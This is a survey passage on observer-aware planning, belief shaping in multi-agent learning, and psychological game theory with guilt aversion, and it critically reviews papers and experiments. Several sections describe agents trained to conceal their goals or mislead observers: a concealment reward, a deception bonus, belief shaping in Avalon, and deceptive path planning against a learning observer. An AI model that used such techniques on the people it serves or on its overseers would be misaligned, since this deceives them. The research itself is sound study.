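Robotics researchers had already defined several ways in which behaviour can be easy to interpret, and Miura and Zilberstein express them as different rewards in the same model. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) brings the same notions together in another model of an observer's changing beliefs.

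Legible behaviour reveals the agent's true type, so its reward is minus the distance between the observer's belief and certainty about that type. Explicable behaviour looks purposeful, so its reward penalises the probability that the observer assigns to an added type that acts at random. Predictable behaviour lets the observer guess what comes next. In a version for uncertain environments by Salomé Lepers and colleagues, the observer guesses the most probable next action, and the agent loses 1 if the guess is wrong.

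At the junction, these criteria disagree:

| Criterion | Reward for left | Reward for ahead | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility | −0.27 | −0.90 | left |
| Explicability (L, R and random equally likely) | −0.45 | −0.27 | ahead |
| Predictability of the next action | −1 | 0 | ahead |

The observer expects the agent to go ahead with probability 0.69, because an R-agent almost certainly would and an L-agent might. A predictable agent does what the observer expects, but a legible agent has to do otherwise. An agent that wants to hide its goal can use the same model with a reward for the observer's uncertainty.

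The legible agent would even give up some task reward to be clearer to the observer. With a legibility weight of 1, an L-agent in a one-step problem still goes left if doing so lowers its task reward by less than about 0.5. In a longer problem it would give up more, because the observer remembers what she has seen and the agent receives the legibility benefit at every later step. By contrast, timing made no difference with the undiscounted information-gain bonus.

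Using the belief term alone can lead to odd behaviour. In one of Miura and Zilberstein's examples, a robot arm must show that it can handle an awkwardly shaped block, so it picks the block up and puts it down, and may repeat this indefinitely. Adding a reward for explicability stops the repetition. In a maze, adding the same reward shortens the detour that a legible agent makes to show which of two goals it is not heading for. Miura and Zilberstein also let the agent send messages in *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication*.

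Because the reward depends on the history, a planner cannot just compute one value for each state. Miura and Zilberstein prove that, for a Bayesian observer and a finite horizon, the problem is PSPACE-complete, like solving an ordinary finite-horizon POMDP. Their exact search ran out of time or memory on several small tasks. A search by random simulation improved on the ordinary optimal policy in every task but one, where that policy was already the best.

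### When the observer sees only part of what happens

In practice an observer often loses sight of the agent. Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025), in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, give her an observation $o$ in place of the state and the action. The agent still sees everything, including what she observes, so it can work out her belief exactly:

$$b'(s') \propto \sum_a O(a,s',o) \sum_s T(s,a,s')\,\pi_{\text{obs}}(a\mid s)\, b(s)$$

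Here $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ is the softmax policy that she expects the agent to follow. The belief $b$ now covers the full state, which includes the agent's goal, and from it one can compute her belief about anything else of interest, such as the next action. If we treat the pair of state and observer belief as the state, Bellman's equation becomes

$$V(s,b) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,b,a,s',b') + \gamma V(s',b')\big]$$

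This looks like the equation for a belief MDP, but its solution lacks the convexity that POMDP solvers rely on. Take the junction again, let $p$ be the observer's initial belief in L, and let the reward simply be her belief in L afterwards. The value of going left is then

$$\frac{0.5\,p}{0.5\,p+0.12\,(1-p)}$$

which is 0 at $p=0$, 0.81 at $p=0.5$ and 1 at $p=1$. It bends downwards, although the reward is linear in her belief. In a POMDP, the agent would multiply the value of each later belief by the probability of the observation that leads to it. That probability is the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel and the value stays linear. Here the agent knows what it will do, so the observer sees it go left with probability 1 whatever $p$ is, and nothing cancels.

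The value can also jump. Lepers and colleagues trace this to OAMDPs, and the junction shows how it can happen. Unless the observer is certain of L, she bets on "ahead", and an agent that goes left loses 1. If she is certain of L, the two actions are equally probable, so she guesses at random and the agent's expected loss drops to 0.5. Bayes' rule can also produce jumps. When an observation rules out R, an observer who gave L any positive probability becomes certain of it, but one who gave it zero probability cannot update.

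A planner therefore cannot safely assume that similar beliefs have similar values. Lepers and colleagues store a separate value for each pair that their search visits. In *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (2024), Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein instead lay a regular grid over the observer's beliefs and prove guarantees for the resulting algorithms.

Lepers and colleagues tested their planner in mazes where the observer can see only some of the cells. They compared it with the softmax policy that the observer expects and with the policy that is optimal for reaching the goal:

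| Criterion | Observer-aware | Optimal for the task alone | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility, left goal | −3.59 | −4.12 | −6.76 |
| Legibility, middle goal | −3.10 | −3.56 | −7.59 |
| Legibility, unreliable sightings | −3.02 | −3.26 | −4.32 |
| Explicability | −1.05 | −1.51 | −3.09 |
| Predictable actions | −1.61 | −3.41 | −6.30 |
| Predictable states | −2.46 | −8.40 | −10.99 |

They emphasise the large improvement over the softmax policy, but that policy sometimes chooses worse actions by design. Compared with the optimal policy, observer-aware planning reduces the loss by 7 to 13% for legibility, about 30% for explicability, and 53 to 71% for predictability. The scores are also computed for an observer who reasons as the planner assumes. No people watched the mazes, so the results show that the planner optimises its objective, but not whether anyone would find the behaviour clear.

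Some of the behaviour is peculiar. An agent heading for the left goal enters the leftmost visible cell and returns to it several times, so that the observer sees it there repeatedly before it moves on. When the observer can see the agent only half the time, the agent takes a longer route with more visible cells. An agent rewarded only for predictable actions may never reach its goal. In one maze, it enters a hidden corridor and repeats "down" forever. The observer thinks it is somewhere else, where "down" would be the sensible move, so she predicts every action correctly and the agent loses no reward. Adding the ordinary penalty for each step solves the problem, because the agent then loses reward for every step it stays in the corridor.

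### A reward for predicting what others believe

In these models the agent receives its description of the observer's mind ready-made. Learning agents have to acquire one. Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents an extra reward for second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what other agents believe:

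$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{tom}}$$

The term $r_{\text{tom}}$ is minus the average error in the agent's predictions of other agents' beliefs, and $\lambda$ is a weight the designer must choose. If a door is locked but another agent thinks it is open, the correct prediction is "open". An agent can increase this reward by predicting better, or by acting so that other agents' beliefs are easier to predict, for instance by keeping those agents in view.

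To compare agents' beliefs, Oguntola and colleagues add a layer to each agent's neural network that answers fixed questions about the environment. They train this layer only on the true answers and not on the task reward, so no agent can gain by reporting false beliefs. The method needs access to every agent's beliefs only during training.

The test was a small game with two landmarks, one of which was the target. Two cooperating agents scored by having one of them near the target while the adversary stayed away from it, and the adversary had to infer the target from their movements. Without second-order prediction, the cooperating agents earned 2.21 and the adversary −15.17. These scores changed to 2.76 and −17.78 when the cooperating agents received the extra reward, and to 1.64 and −14.01 when the adversary received it instead. Each side did better when it learned to predict the other.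 Oguntola and colleagues call these results preliminary. They come from one simple environment and five training runs per condition, with the best settings chosen for each.

### Beliefs as a means to reward

A designer who rewards legibility or concealment decides in advance what the observer should believe, which can be a mistake. In the board game Avalon, where a hidden team of spies tries to sabotage missions, a player may need her allies to recognise her but her opponents not to. Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, therefore leave the task reward unchanged. Their agent influences beliefs only when it expects this to raise its score.

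The observers' beliefs concern the agent's hidden role $z$. Sane and colleagues write Bayes' rule as a softmax:

$$b_{t+1} = \text{softmax}(\ell_t + \ln b_t), \qquad \ell_t^z = \ln \pi(a_t\mid o_t,z)$$

Here $\ell_t^z$ is the log-probability that the agent's policy would have chosen the action in role $z$, given what the agent observes. At the junction, the values for "left" are $\ln 0.5$ and $\ln 0.12$, and the formula again gives 0.81. This form makes it easy to compute how a small change in the policy changes the belief. If the log-probability under role $z$ rises slightly, the updated belief in $z$ rises by $b(1-b)$ times as much. The observer's belief is therefore easiest to change when she is undecided, where the factor is 0.25, compared with about 0.05 when she is 95% sure.

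A second network, the critic, learns to estimate the agent's future task reward from its observation and the estimated beliefs of all observers. During training, the method applies the belief update for $k$ steps along the actions the agent took and evaluates the critic at the resulting beliefs. It then calculates which changes to the policy would have raised that value and adds them to an ordinary learning step. Earlier methods influenced opponents through how they learn. This required differentiating through updates to whole neural networks, which are much larger than a belief over a few roles.

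Sane and colleagues compared their method with an agent trained on the task reward alone and with one that also received a fixed bonus for obscuring its role. The table gives means and standard errors. "Separate" means the agent estimated each observer's point of view individually, which they tried only in Avalon.

| Method | Avalon, win rate | Rescue-the-General, win rate | Coin game, return |
|---|---|---|---|
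| Task reward only | 0.343 ± 0.032 | 0.101 ± 0.042 | −4.96 ± 0.15 |
| Fixed deception bonus | 0.243 ± 0.098 | 0.047 ± 0.011 | −5.31 ± 0.29 |
| Belief shaping, $k=1$ | 0.363 ± 0.110 | 0.185 ± 0.073 | −5.00 ± 0.25 |
| Belief shaping, $k=3$ | 0.423 ± 0.088 | 0.205 ± 0.138 | −5.01 ± 0.20 |
| Belief shaping, $k=5$ | 0.413 ± 0.039 | 0.066 ± 0.016 | −4.23 ± 0.85 |
| Belief shaping, $k=1$, separate | 0.557 ± 0.048 | | |
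| Belief shaping, $k=3$, separate | 0.507 ± 0.012 | | |

They conclude that a hard-coded deception objective is harmful and that agents need to plan beliefs several steps ahead. The evidence for both claims is weak. The fixed bonus does worse than the task reward alone in all three games, but only by about one standard error of the difference each time. Without separate estimates, belief shaping beats the task reward by less than one standard error, even with the best $k$ for each game. Belief shaping has a clear advantage only in Avalon with separate estimates, where the win rate rises from 0.34 to 0.56. Even there, one step of lookahead does at least as well as three, so the gain seems to come from keeping track of who believes what.

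There is also reason to expect long lookahead to fail, because the agent only estimates what the observers can see and its errors add up. Sane and colleagues prove that if each log-probability is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the estimated belief after $k$ steps is off by at most $2k\varepsilon$, summed over roles. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is 0.6 after three steps and 1.0 after five, out of a maximum possible difference of 2. This is consistent with the drop at $k=5$ in Rescue-the-General, where agents have to interpret images.

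Every agent in these experiments trained alongside the opponents it later faced. Sane and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may not be able to influence opponents it hasn't trained with in the same way.

### Observers who catch on

The planning models depend on convenient assumptions about the observer. Miura and Zilberstein assume that the observer never acts and that the agent knows exactly how she interprets what she sees. Under these and a few other assumptions, a much harder model, in which each agent plans by modelling the other, reduces to an OAMDP. The pedestrian in their own example breaks the first assumption by crossing the road, but they argue that the car has to adapt to her rather than the reverse.

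The observer also wrongly expects the agent to pursue its goal with occasional mistakes, when in fact it chooses its actions based on how they will affect her belief. If the agent behaves legibly, this error only makes her slower to recognise its goal. At the junction, a legible L-agent always goes left and a legible R-agent always goes ahead, so an observer who knew this would be certain of the goal after one step.

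An agent that wants to mislead the observer relies on her mistake about its policy. Suppose it goes ahead whichever goal it has. The observer in the model lowers her belief in L to 0.36, but one who knew the policy would learn nothing and stay at 0.5, since a Bayesian's average belief after observing must equal her prior. Miura and Zilberstein note that an observer who suspects manipulation may draw the opposite conclusion from the one the agent intended, and that a belief function could in principle include such reasoning. The designer would then have to model what the observer thinks the agent wants her to think. Sane and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by computing the observers' beliefs from the agent's actual policy, so that when the policy changes, what observers infer from an action changes too.

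An observer can also learn from experience without any theory of the agent's motives. Earlier work on concealing a destination, such as *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains* (Lewis and Miller, 2023), gave the observer a fixed rule for inferring the goal. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces that rule with a neural network initially trained only on direct routes. In each of 400 rounds, the network receives roughly the first half of the agent's route on a map and predicts which of five places is the destination. It then updates on the full route and the correct answer.

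Methods designed for a fixed observer conceal the destination fairly well at first, but by the last of the 400 rounds the observer recognises it early in the route. An agent that adjusts after every round has the same problem, because it is always responding to the observer as she was one round earlier. Cao and colleagues' method also learns across rounds how the observer tends to change. It keeps the probability she assigns to the true destination lower than the other methods do throughout, though its routes are slightly longer.

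In a further test, pursuers head for whichever destination the observer thinks most likely. They catch the agent more often as the observer gains experience, whichever method the agent uses, though the increase is slowest for Cao and colleagues' method. The test also favours the agent, because during training it receives the observer's probabilities for all five destinations after every round, which a real adversary would have no reason to disclose.

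## Utilities that depend on beliefs about beliefs

An agent in an observer-aware MDP uses a fixed rule to predict what the observer will conclude, and the rule becomes inaccurate once the observer understands what the agent is doing. Game theorists avoid this problem by letting all the players reason about one another and looking for strategies and beliefs in which nobody is mistaken. But utility in an ordinary game depends only on what the players do, so these games can't represent people who care about what others expect of them.

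Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020), in *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, give the example of a traveller who feels guilty if she tips a taxi driver less than he expects. If she has $M$ in her wallet and tips $t$, and the driver expects $e$, her utility is

$$M - t - \theta \max(0,\; e - t)$$

where $\theta$ measures how strongly she feels guilt. If $\theta$ is above 1, every dollar she holds back below $e$ costs her more than a dollar in guilt, so she tips exactly what she thinks the driver expects. She cannot see $e$, so she has to act on a second-order belief. Her best tip changes with the driver's expectation even though each tip leaves both of them with the same money as before, and no utility function on tips alone can represent that.

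### Psychological games and their equilibria

*Psychological Games and Sequential Rationality* (John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti, 1989) introduced psychological games, in which each player's utility depends on her beliefs as well as on everyone's actions.

Her beliefs form a hierarchy. A strategy gives a probability to each of a player's actions, and her first-order belief is a probability distribution over the other players' strategies. Her second-order belief is a joint distribution over their strategies and their first-order beliefs, and the hierarchy continues in this way without end. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2024), in *Expectation vs. Reality*, write it for player $i$ as

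$$B_i^1 = \Delta(\Sigma_{-i}), \qquad B_i^{k+1} = \Delta\big(\Sigma_{-i} \times B_{-i}^1 \times \dots \times B_{-i}^k\big)$$

where $\Sigma_{-i}$ contains the strategies of everyone except $i$, and $\Delta(X)$ means all probability distributions over $X$. The levels overlap, because a second-order belief also implies probabilities for the others' strategies. Geanakoplos and colleagues require the overlapping parts to agree, and require every player to believe that the same holds for the others.

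A psychological equilibrium is a set of strategies $\sigma^*$ and beliefs $b^*$ that meets two conditions:

$$b^* = \beta(\sigma^*), \qquad u_i(b_i^*, \sigma^*) \;\ge\; u_i\big(b_i^*, (\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}^*)\big) \;\text{ for every player } i \text{ and strategy } \sigma_i$$

The first condition makes all beliefs correct, because $\beta(\sigma^*)$ is the hierarchy in which everyone is certain of the true strategies, certain that the others are certain of them, and so on. The second makes each strategy optimal given the beliefs. Since $b_i^*$ is the same on both sides of the inequality, each player evaluates a change of strategy as if everyone's beliefs would stay the same.

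The observers in the last section had beliefs about the agent's type, which was fixed before the agent acted. In a psychological game, utility depends on beliefs about what the players will choose, so the payoffs cannot be calculated until the game is solved.

Game theorists often defend the equilibrium assumption that beliefs are correct by saying that people who play repeatedly learn what others do. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2009), in *Dynamic psychological games*, point out that this defence is weaker for beliefs about beliefs, because a player typically sees what the others did but not what they had believed.

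### A proposal that should be a surprise

Geanakoplos and colleagues give the example of a woman who can send her partner flowers or chocolates. He likes both, but she enjoys surprising him, so she sends whichever he thinks less likely. If he were sure of one gift, she would send the other, so in the only equilibrium she sends each with probability 1/2. In an ordinary game with finitely many actions and one active player, the payoff from each action is fixed. Some action is therefore at least as good as all the others, and choosing it with certainty is an equilibrium. This means that no fixed payoffs for flowers and chocolates can reproduce her preferences.

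A similar example shows how this can leave her worse off. Suppose she is deciding whether to propose marriage tonight, and $\alpha$ is the probability her partner assigns to her proposing. Proposing is worth $1 - 2\alpha$ to her and not proposing is worth 0. If he is sure she will propose, proposing is worth −1 and she won't. If he is sure she won't, it is worth 1 and she will. His belief can be correct only if she is indifferent, which requires $\alpha = 1/2$. This is the only equilibrium, and its value to her is 0.

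If she instead lets a lottery decide, so that she proposes with probability $p$, and he knows $p$, then his expectation equals $p$ and her expected utility is $p(1-2p)$. Her best choice is $p = 1/4$, where her expected utility is 1/8.

She will abandon this plan as soon as he believes it, unless something binds her to it. Once $\alpha$ is 1/4, proposing for certain is worth 1/2, whereas following the lottery is worth only 1/8. He can work this out, so he will not believe that she will follow the plan.

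The difference comes from whether she treats $\alpha$ as fixed. If she does, raising the probability of a proposal changes her utility at the rate $1 - 2\alpha$. When she chooses a plan that he will know, the rate is $1 - 4p$, because a higher probability also makes the proposal less of a surprise on every evening when she makes it. A proposer who isn't bound to a plan ignores that effect and proposes twice as often as would be best for her. Ely and colleagues' novelist, who must commit to some dull books to keep her readers uncertain, has the same problem.

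Battigalli and Dufwenberg interpret a player's mixed strategy as the other players' shared uncertainty about what she will do. In equilibrium, then, she doesn't have to toss a coin, and she may have already made her choice without her partner knowing what it is.

Expectations can also support the behaviour they predict. In the Bravery Game, which Battigalli and Dufwenberg adapt from Geanakoplos and colleagues, Bob can be bold or timid, and Ann, who has no choice to make, thinks he will be bold with probability $\alpha$. Being bold is worth $2 - \alpha$ to him and being timid $3(1-\alpha)$, so he prefers to be bold if $\alpha$ is above 1/2. There are three equilibria:

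| Ann's expectation that Bob is bold | What Bob does | Value to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | timid | 3 |
| 1/2 | indifferent | 1.5 |
| 1 | bold | 1 |

Bob is best off if Ann expects nothing of him. But if she expects him to be bold, being timid would give him a utility of 0, so he is better off being bold.

At least one psychological equilibrium exists if each player has finitely many actions and utilities vary continuously with beliefs. As $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1, the value of proposing falls continuously from 1 to −1, so it must pass through 0, where the woman is indifferent. If proposing were instead worth 1 when $\alpha$ is at most 1/2 and −1 when it is higher, she would propose for certain in the first case and not at all in the second. His expectation would be wrong in both cases, so the game would have no equilibrium.

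### Guilt in a trust game

In games with several moves, a player's action can change what the others think she believed. The standard example is a trust game. Player A can stay out, which gives each player 5, or go in and let B decide. If B shares, both get 10. If he keeps the money, he gets 14 and A gets nothing.

Battigalli and Dufwenberg model guilt by subtracting from B's money an amount proportional to how far A's payoff $\pi_A$ falls short of what she initially expected:

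$$u_B = \pi_B - \theta \max\big(0,\; \mathbb{E}_A[\pi_A] - \pi_A\big)$$

If A went in thinking that B would share with probability $a$, she expected $10a$, and keeping the money lets her down by the whole amount. B does not know $a$. Writing $\tau$ for his estimate of it once A has gone in, the outcomes are:

| Outcome | A's money | B's money | B's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stays out | 5 | 5 | 5 |
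| A goes in, B shares | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A goes in, B keeps | 0 | 14 | $14 - 10\theta\tau$ |

B shares if $10 \ge 14 - 10\theta\tau$, that is, if $\theta\tau \ge 0.4$. He therefore shares only if he is sensitive enough to guilt and believes that A was counting on him.

With $\theta = 1$, two outcomes support themselves. If everyone expects sharing, $\tau$ is 1, keeping is worth only 4 to B, and he shares, so A is right to go in. If everyone expects B to keep the money, $\tau$ is 0 and keeping is worth 14, so A is right to stay out. (In a third equilibrium $\tau$ is exactly 0.4 and B is indifferent, but A expects only 4 from going in and stays out.)

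If the players care only about money, backward induction gives a single answer. B prefers 14 to 10, so he keeps the money, and A foresees this and stays out. The method works in ordinary games because the last player to move chooses between fixed outcomes and does not need to know how the game got there. With guilt, B's last choice depends on what A expected at the beginning, and A's expectation should depend on B's last choice, so backward induction cannot start by solving the end of the game.

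### What going in reveals

A's move is evidence about her expectations. She gets 5 for certain if she stays out and expects $10a$ if she goes in, so a rational A who cares only about money goes in only if $a$ is at least 0.5. When B sees her go in, he can infer this, so $\tau$ is at least 0.5. With $\theta = 1$, that exceeds the 0.4 he needs, so he shares. A can foresee this and goes in, confident that he will share. Game theorists use the term forward induction for inferring the beliefs behind an earlier choice. Here it selects trust over the equilibrium in which A stays out.

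The argument needs $\theta$ to be above 0.8. If it lies between 0.4 and 0.8, sharing is still an equilibrium, but A's move alone does not prove enough confidence to make B share. Battigalli and Dufwenberg show that giving A more ways to invest can close most of this gap. In their version, A can divide a small surplus at once, so that each player gets 1, or put it into one of several projects that B then controls. Suppose there are four, and each player would get 1.25, 1.5, 1.75 or 2 if B shares. The reasoning climbs from one to the next:

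1. A gives up a sure 1 for the smallest project only if she thinks that B will share its proceeds with probability at least $1/1.25 = 0.8$.
2. If that is enough to make B share, A can count on 1.25 from the smallest project. Choosing the second therefore reveals a confidence of at least $1.25/1.5 \approx 0.83$.
3. By the same argument, the third project reveals at least 0.86 and the largest at least 0.875. B would share in every case, and A chooses the largest.

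With $L$ projects, B's guilt has to be only $1 + 1/L$ times the minimum that makes sharing possible at all. This factor is 2 with a single project and 1.25 here.

The 1989 framework cannot express any of this, because it lets utility depend only on the beliefs that players hold before the game begins. Battigalli and Dufwenberg extended it in 2009 so that utility can depend on beliefs at every point in the game, and directly on other players' beliefs. B's guilt can then be a function of $a$, which is in A's mind, and $\tau$ enters only when B works out his expected utility. This separates what B cares about from what he knows, and it suits models of people who care about their reputation or of a doctor who worries about a patient's anxiety.

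The extension leaves open which solution method to use, and the choice affects the predictions. Sequential equilibrium, the standard concept for games with several moves, assumes that players never revise their beliefs about what others believe. If B expects A to stay out and she goes in, he treats it as a slip and keeps the money as planned, so the equilibrium without trust remains. Battigalli and Dufwenberg question this assumption, particularly when players care about one another's intentions. They construct a game in which no outcome satisfies both sequential equilibrium and forward induction, although in typical ordinary games at least one does.

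Forward induction needs strong assumptions. B must believe that A is rational and went in to make money, and A must know how prone B is to guilt. Battigalli and Dufwenberg concede that the second assumption "may be a stretch" outside families and groups of friends. If A might have gone in by mistake, or because she wanted B to have the extra money, B can infer less from her move about what she expected.

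B may respond to kindness instead of feeling guilt. A's expectations then have the opposite effect, because going in looks less generous if she was confident of getting 10 back. Battigalli and Dufwenberg analyze a version in which B returns kindness for kindness and the payoffs are (1,1) if A stays out, (2,2) if B shares and (0,4) if he keeps the money. At one level of sensitivity to kindness, the only equilibrium has A going in and expecting B to share with probability 3/4. If she were certain that he would share, going in would not be kind enough to make him do so. If she were certain that he would keep the money, going in would be so kind that he would share, so no certain expectation can be correct, as with the surprise proposal.

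### Plans that change their own value

Third, Battigalli and Dufwenberg added dependence on plans. What A expects to get depends on what she plans to do later as well as on what B will do. If she planned to go in and then throw away whatever B gave her, B could keep the money without letting her down.

A player's own plans can matter to her in the same way. In one of their examples, Ann can opt out and get nothing, or trust Bob with 4 dollars. He can take 3 and leave her 1, or let her divide the money. She can then split it equally or reward him by giving him 3. Suppose she thinks he is equally likely to do either, and that every dollar she gets below what she expected hurts as much as losing 8 dollars. If she plans to split, she expects 1.50. If Bob then takes the 3 dollars, she is disappointed by 0.50 and her utility is $1 - 4 = -3$. If he lets her choose, her utility is 2, so the plan's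 expected utility is −0.5. If she plans to reward him, she gets 1 whatever he does, so she is never disappointed and her utility is 1.

Planning to reward Bob is best at the start, but if he lets her choose, she gets 2 from splitting and 1 from rewarding him, so she will split. Because she knows this, she opts out and gets nothing. Trusting Bob would have been worth 1 to her if she could have committed to rewarding him. Caplin and Leahy's model of anticipatory feelings leads to the same kind of inconsistency, as with the patient who dreads an appointment she will keep.

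A single person can even have two plans that each support themselves. Battigalli and Dufwenberg consider a choice between a sure payment and a bet that pays 2 or nothing with equal probability. Take a sure payment of 0.6 and a person for whom each dollar of disappointment costs 2:

| What she planned | Utility if she takes the payment | Utility if she bets |
|---|---|---|
| To take the payment | 0.6 | 0.4 |
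| To bet | −0.2 | 0 |

She does best to carry out whichever plan she made. Taking the payment is the better plan, but someone who had planned to take the bet would be disappointed to settle for 0.6.

A player's problem is much simpler if her utility does not depend on her own plans. Battigalli and Dufwenberg show that one can then fix all her beliefs, including how she would update them after every move, and treat her problem as an ordinary decision tree. Working backwards through the tree finds her best strategy for those beliefs, and changing a single move cannot improve it. The remaining difficulty is finding beliefs that are right, or at least reasonable, for all players at once.

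### Do people act on what others expect?

Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg tested guilt aversion in *Promises and Partnership* (2006) with real money and almost the same trust game. If B cooperated, he got $10 and rolled a die for A. She got nothing if it showed one particular number and $12 otherwise. Her average was therefore $10, as before, but if she got nothing, she could not tell whether B had kept the money or she had been unlucky. In some sessions, B could first send A a written message.

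| | No message | Message from B |
|---|---|---|
| A goes in | 56% | 74% |
| B cooperates | 44% | 67% |
| Both | 20% | 50% |

If players care only about money, a non-binding message should not change how they act. Guilt aversion explains why such a message can increase cooperation. When B promises to cooperate, A expects him to, and B would feel guilty about keeping the money because he knows what she expects. Charness and Dufwenberg asked participants to guess what others would do and what others had guessed. Compared with B players who kept the money, those who cooperated tended to think that A expected more cooperation.

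The false consensus effect, people's tendency to assume that others think as they do, could also explain that correlation. If B intends to cooperate for a reason other than guilt, he may assume that most people would, and therefore that A expects him to. His second-order belief would then result from his decision rather than cause it.

In *Testing Guilt Aversion* (2010), Tore Ellingsen and colleagues separated guilt aversion from false consensus by asking the receiving players what they expected and telling the deciding players the answer. The deciding players no longer had to guess, so false consensus could not produce a correlation. In all three experiments, the correlation between generosity and the other player's expectation was close to zero.

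The average effect of others' expectations can be near zero even when people care about them. Some people may enjoy exceeding expectations, which Battigalli and Dufwenberg describe as the opposite of guilt, and they gain more from being generous to somebody who expects little. *Surprising Gifts* (2015), by Kiryl Khalmetski and colleagues, reports an experiment on dividing money in which some people gave more to recipients who expected more and others gave less, so the effects partly cancelled out. In a trust game, a wish to return kindness could also hide the effect of guilt, because A's trust looks less kind when A expects a lot in return.

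Promises may also work without guilt. In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008), Christoph Vanberg let pairs exchange messages, then gave some of the B players a new partner, who did not know about the switch. A new partner who had received a promise from someone else had the same reason to expect cooperation, but B had promised her nothing. B players were more likely to cooperate with the person they had made the promise to, which suggests that they cared about keeping their own word. In *Promises and Expectations* (2017), however, Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer experimentally varied the expectations facing people who had made promises, and found that higher expectations made them more likely to keep their word.

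These experiments support a narrower claim than the theory makes. Disappointing someone seems to matter after a promise, but a stranger's expectation has little effect on average, and its effect on any one person may be positive or negative. Guilt may have limits even among people prone to it. Battigalli and Dufwenberg note that a traveller whose taxi driver expected everything in her wallet might find him obnoxious and enjoy giving him nothing.

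The die in Charness and Dufwenberg's game separates two kinds of guilt. A player who dislikes letting A down should cooperate whether or not A can find out what he did. A player who dislikes being blamed can safely keep the money if A is certain that he cooperated, because she will blame the die for her loss. In an ordinary game, what players learn after the last move cannot affect how anyone plays. According to Battigalli and Dufwenberg, an experiment by Steven Tadelis showed that it does affect how people play a trust game.

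### Computing psychological equilibria

Kwiatkowska and colleagues built the first software that finds psychological equilibria. It extends PRISM-games, a model checker (a program that calculates what a system can or will do from a formal description of that system).

For games in which everyone moves once, the method uses the fact that all beliefs are correct in equilibrium. It can therefore replace both a player's belief about an action and another player's belief about that belief with the action's probability, which reduces the infinite hierarchy of beliefs to a few unknown numbers. The program considers each set of actions that the players might use with positive probability. For each set, it looks for probabilities at which each player's used actions are equally good and none of their unused actions is better. If there are several solutions, it returns the one with the highest total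 utility.

One test case is the confidence game of Geanakoplos and colleagues. A woman submits a proposal, which goes at random to one of two reviewers. The second reviewer always rejects. The first gets 1 for rejecting and $6q$ for accepting, where $q$ is the probability of acceptance that he thinks she expects. If he accepts with probability $p$, the correct value of $q$ is $p/2$, so he is willing to accept if $3p \ge 1$ and willing to reject if $3p \le 1$. The equilibria are $p = 0$, $p = 1/3$ and $p = 1$, and they give the woman utilities of 0, −0.89 and −1, respectively. She does worst in the equilibrium where acceptance is most likely, because higher expectations make rejection more painful and half of all proposals still go to the second reviewer.

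The search slows quickly as actions are added, because a player with $n$ actions can use $2^n - 1$ different selections of them. Two players with ten actions each already require more than a million separate searches. In an ordinary game where only one player has a choice, checking her individual actions is enough to find the best equilibrium. This is not enough in a psychological game, because she may be indifferent between her actions while another player's utility is highest if she randomises. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give a case in which the best probability is 0.45.

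They also model a pedestrian who may cross illegally in front of a car. The car can slow down or keep its speed, and the pedestrian's fear of a penalty is $\mu$ times the probability of crossing. There is always an equilibrium in which the car keeps its speed and the pedestrian waits. With $\mu = 2$ there is another, in which the pedestrian crosses half the time and the car slows down three quarters of the time, so in one encounter in eight the pedestrian crosses while the car keeps its speed. Their formulas imply that, in this second equilibrium, raising $\mu$ makes the car slow down more often, until it always does at $\mu = 4$, but does not change how often the pedestrian crosses. At $\mu = 5$, the pedestrian waits in every equilibrium. The example shows what the software can do, but its utilities are invented, so it isn't evidence about how people cross roads.

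Games with several stages are harder to solve because utilities at the end may depend on beliefs held at the beginning, as in the trust game. Kwiatkowska and colleagues therefore allow the utility in each state to depend only on expectations about the actions in that same state. Their program can then work backwards and solve one small game per state. A ten-round version of the crossing game has 506 states and takes about a minute to solve. The restriction excludes games in which a player's utility depends on an earlier decision, so Kwiatkowska and colleagues convert two well-known games about reciprocity into games with simultaneous moves.

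B's guilt in the trust game satisfies the restriction, because it depends on how likely he was to share at the point where he chooses. With $\theta = 1$, the program's rule would select sharing, but only because sharing gives a total of 20 rather than 14. B's reason for sharing is what A's decision to go in reveals to him, which the program cannot represent.

### Learners with guilt

An earlier paper, *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020), added guilt to the rewards of agents that learn by trial and error. It used the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters do best by catching a stag together, but either can catch a hare alone. In one version, each gets 40 for a joint stag and 20 if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 30. It is an equilibrium for both to hunt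 the stag or for both to hunt hares, but ordinary learners often settle on hares because hunting them is safer.

Each guilt-averse agent estimates how likely its partner is to hunt the stag and how likely the partner thinks the agent is to do so. From these estimates, it calculates the payoff $\phi$ that the partner expects. If the partner gets less than $\phi$, the agent subtracts $\theta$ times the shortfall from its own reward. This penalty is meant to change which strategies are best, unlike the potential-based shaping used to speed up learning.

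Suppose $\phi$ is 25 and $\theta$ is 5, and the partner hunts hares. If the agent hunts hares too, it gets 20, but the partner gets 5 less than it expected, and guilt reduces the agent's reward to −5. If the agent hunts the stag alone, it gets nothing, but the partner gets 30 and there is no guilt. The agent therefore prefers the stag even when its partner hunts hares. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if $\phi$ is above 20 and guilt is strong enough, hunting the stag together becomes the only equilibrium in which neither player randomises.

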